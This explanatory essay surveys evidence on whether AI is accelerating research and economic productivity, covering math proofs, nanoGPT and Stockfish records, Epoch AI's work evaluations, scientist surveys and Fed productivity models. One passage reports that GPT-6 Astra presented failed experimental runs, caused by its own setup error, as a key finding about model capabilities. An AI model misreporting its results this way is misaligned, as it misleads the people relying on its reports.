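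The same month, OpenAI and Anthropic each used AI to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false so that a list of simple conditions all hold. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n steps. The hypothesis was that the worst case takes exponentially many steps with any algorithm, though perhaps as few as 1.01^n. The new algorithms need 2^o(n) steps, which eventually grows more slowly than any such exponential. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments now rest on a false assumption.

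The Clay Institute chose its seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians solved one of them in the next 26 years. Between September and November 2026, AI helped solve two more, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, as well as half of the Yang–Mills problem. At the old rate, the chance of two solutions in three months would be less than one in ten thousand. But famous problems get unusual attention. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) notes that AI companies use proofs to showcase their models, so progress on ordinary research questions may have sped up much less.

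Mathematicians also can't yet learn much from the Riemann proof. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was easier to understand. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

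### The nanoGPT contest and other records

The closest public test of AI research is nanoGPT, a collective contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Everyone uses the same hardware, and the clock stops when the model's prediction error on text it hasn't seen falls to a fixed target. A new record therefore has to come from better methods or code, much like an improvement in pretraining at an AI company. Runs are also short, so limited computing power should hold contestants back far less than it does researchers working on large models.

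METR counted five records attributed to AI, which together account for a fairly small share of the progress. It quotes the AI researcher Jerry Tworek, who joked that everyone had "at least a few nights of good sleep ahead" because people had spent so many tokens on the contest with so little result.

The contest has sped up since August 2025, but it is not clearly faster than in 2024, when contestants were mostly catching up with methods that leading companies already used. They made little progress from January to August 2025 and have improved the record regularly since September. METR thinks it conceivable that contestants were using AI without crediting it. The revival also began at about the time Anthropic's models started improving faster, but the contest could have picked up for many other reasons.

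The far more impressive-looking result from Anthropic's own test, a 52-fold speedup by Mythos Preview, came on a small training program with plenty of room for improvement, whereas a nanoGPT record has to beat every earlier contestant. Contestants may also get less help from AI than company researchers do, since Anthropic limited how much Claude Fable 5 would help develop frontier language models. The contest is some evidence against a dramatic acceleration in AI research, but it doesn't rule out faster acceleration inside the companies.

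METR's six other series on algorithms show no clear change either. The chess engine Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and its developers have credited a language model with only one small change, which made the program 0.6% faster. People found every improvement to the best proven bound on the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices, most recently in 2024. AI does hold the speed record for training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures, after cutting the previous time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, but earlier records include gains of a similar size.

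### Why the pattern is uneven

METR suggests four possible reasons why fields differ: how much people spend on AI, how difficult the work is for AI, how much companies keep secret, and how good the records are.

Spending clearly helped in security, where Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws. But a lack of spending is a poor explanation for the slow progress on algorithms. People spent heavily on nanoGPT for little return, while in January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues improved on the best known results for all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost. METR finds it puzzling that such methods haven't sped up progress across the public records as a whole.

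Secrecy could hide a lot of progress in AI methods. Companies disclose some of their gains, but the disclosures can be hard to interpret. For example, Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made one part of Gemini's training code 23% faster. This cut total training time by only 1%, which implies that the part had taken up about 5% of it. Secrecy can't explain the results for chess engines or matrix multiplication, where AI companies have little reason to hide a discovery.

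Poor data could also conceal a speed-up. The makers of Gurobi, a program for solving scheduling and planning problems, publish one speed figure a year, so any gain in 2026 wouldn't show yet. But the data on Stockfish, a chess program, are excellent. A third party tests every development version in 20,000 games against the same opponent on the same machine, and the results still show no acceleration.

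Difficulty is the most convincing explanation. A tally of vulnerabilities or solved problems rises with every success, however easy, whereas a record improves only when somebody beats the best result so far. AI can search thousands of neglected programs or conjectures, so a system as good as a competent specialist could greatly increase the tallies through the amount of work it does, yet hardly affect the records.

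This doesn't explain the Riemann proof, since generations of the best specialists had failed to find one. The difference also can't be only that computers can check proofs, because they can score chess engines just as easily. AI may be better at proofs than at making mature programs faster, or those programs may have little room left to improve.

### Work that people have to judge

Much professional work has no automatic check. Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and had people grade the results by the standard it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met that standard on any task in the November round. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. On the research tasks, the models tended to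 reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings.

A score of 65% means that the work met 65% of the requirements, not that AI can do 65% of the job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from the previous round, in October. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little output, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who trusted the report would have been misled, even if most of the rest was fine.

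The best score in October was 65%, so models may be improving quickly at this kind of work too, if the two rounds are comparable. Epoch AI also removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Claude Fable 5.1 began usually producing an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that work. Removing such tasks keeps the average score down even as AI does more of the job.

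Scientists report saving a lot of time with AI, but many also report a growing backlog of work. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 637 scientists, found that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that would leave time for about 21% more work. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports that 44% thought their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

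Suppose a laboratory has ten promising ideas a month and can test ten. If AI raises the number of ideas to 15, the laboratory still completes ten tests and its backlog grows by five a month. It will make more discoveries only if AI also helps it choose better ideas or test them faster. Hall quotes James Zou, who builds automated laboratories at Stanford, as saying that automation is so far mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

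Checking AI's output also takes up some of the time it saves. Among the scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time on checking and 46% spent more than a quarter. All these figures come from the scientists' own estimates, and the researchers recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Most of the researchers who ran the survey work for Google or Google DeepMind, which sell AI.

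Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, nevertheless found optimism among 1,819 academic scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. More than half of the average scientist's use for research was for reading and writing rather than laboratory work.

### Has the economy entered a faster regime?

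Over the three years to early 2026, the US economy grew by about 2.5% a year while employment hardly grew at all. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) examines whether this was the start of a new period of high productivity growth. It compares two measures. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity (TFP) also takes account of the equipment and other resources that workers use, so it is meant to capture genuine improvements in technology and methods. In the standard accounting,

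growth of output per hour = growth of TFP + capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour

If capital's share of income is a third and companies give each worker 6% more equipment, output per hour rises 2% without any improvement in total factor productivity.

The Fed's economists use a regime-switching model. It assumes that quarterly productivity growth varies around an average, which stays high or low for years before switching. Nobody can observe which regime the economy is in, so the model estimates the probability of the high-growth regime from the growth figures. As a simplified example, suppose that probability is 20%, and the next quarter's growth is twice as likely in the high-growth regime as in the low-growth one. The probability rises to 33%. A second such quarter raises it to 50%, so it takes several strong quarters to make a switch look likely.

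For the last quarter of 2025, the model's estimated probability of a high-growth regime was 57% based on labour productivity, but only 21% based on TFP. The gap suggests that recent gains came mostly from giving workers more equipment and software. The Fed's economists still see some reason for optimism, because the two measures also diverged early in the computer boom of the 1990s. When they ran the model on data only up to 1997, the estimated probability of a high-growth regime was well short of certainty, even though the boom is obvious in hindsight. But one precedent is weak evidence for a forecast, and the start of a boom would look much like a temporary rise in productivity growth.

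Even a probability near 100% wouldn't establish that AI was the cause, because the model uses only productivity figures and would give the same result if the growth came from better management or any other source. Building AI can also raise output before anyone benefits much from using it. Epoch AI calculated in August that official statistics understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss value created by companies that design chips but don't make them, chiefly Nvidia. Correcting this would make growth look faster, but the extra output comes from selling chips to AI companies, not from other businesses becoming more productive with AI. The Fed's data also end in December 2025, so they can hardly show the effects of models released since then.

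Such a high-growth regime would be modest compared with the changes in AI itself. If output per hour grew by 3% a year instead of 1.5%, it would double in 23 years instead of 47.

### Do institutions set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think people and organisations will determine how fast that transformation happens. Their main example is drug development, where AI may find promising compounds much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. They think these delays could be shortened, and want researchers to study how institutions could test drugs more efficiently. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compared AI to electricity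 and the internet.

They also doubt that AI is as close to automating research as its results on checkable tasks suggest. In their own trial, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers written by leading AI agents. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such open-ended work and on tasks that can be checked automatically.

The usual reply is that adoption lags behind capability. People need time to learn what a new model can do and to reorganise their work around it, so today's productivity figures partly reflect models that are a year or more old. People may also keep doing a task themselves until AI can do it to a professional standard, then hand it over quite suddenly, as happened with Epoch AI's charts. If many tasks reach that point at about the same time, a long period with little effect on the economy could end abruptly.

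This is a good reason not to treat slow economic growth as evidence that AI progress is slow. It doesn't refute the institutional argument, which also implies a lag, but one that persists wherever laws, safety tests or professional rules cause it. That argument applies less to AI companies, which can give their researchers a new model the day it is ready, without waiting for a regulator, and can reorganize their work to suit it. AI research could therefore speed up for years while hospitals and courts changed slowly.

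Telling the two kinds of delay apart would require tracking tasks that AI already does well. If people mainly need time to adapt, those tasks should pass to AI within a few years, even in regulated fields. If institutions set the pace, a task that software companies quickly hand to AI should stay with people much longer in hospitals, until the rules change.
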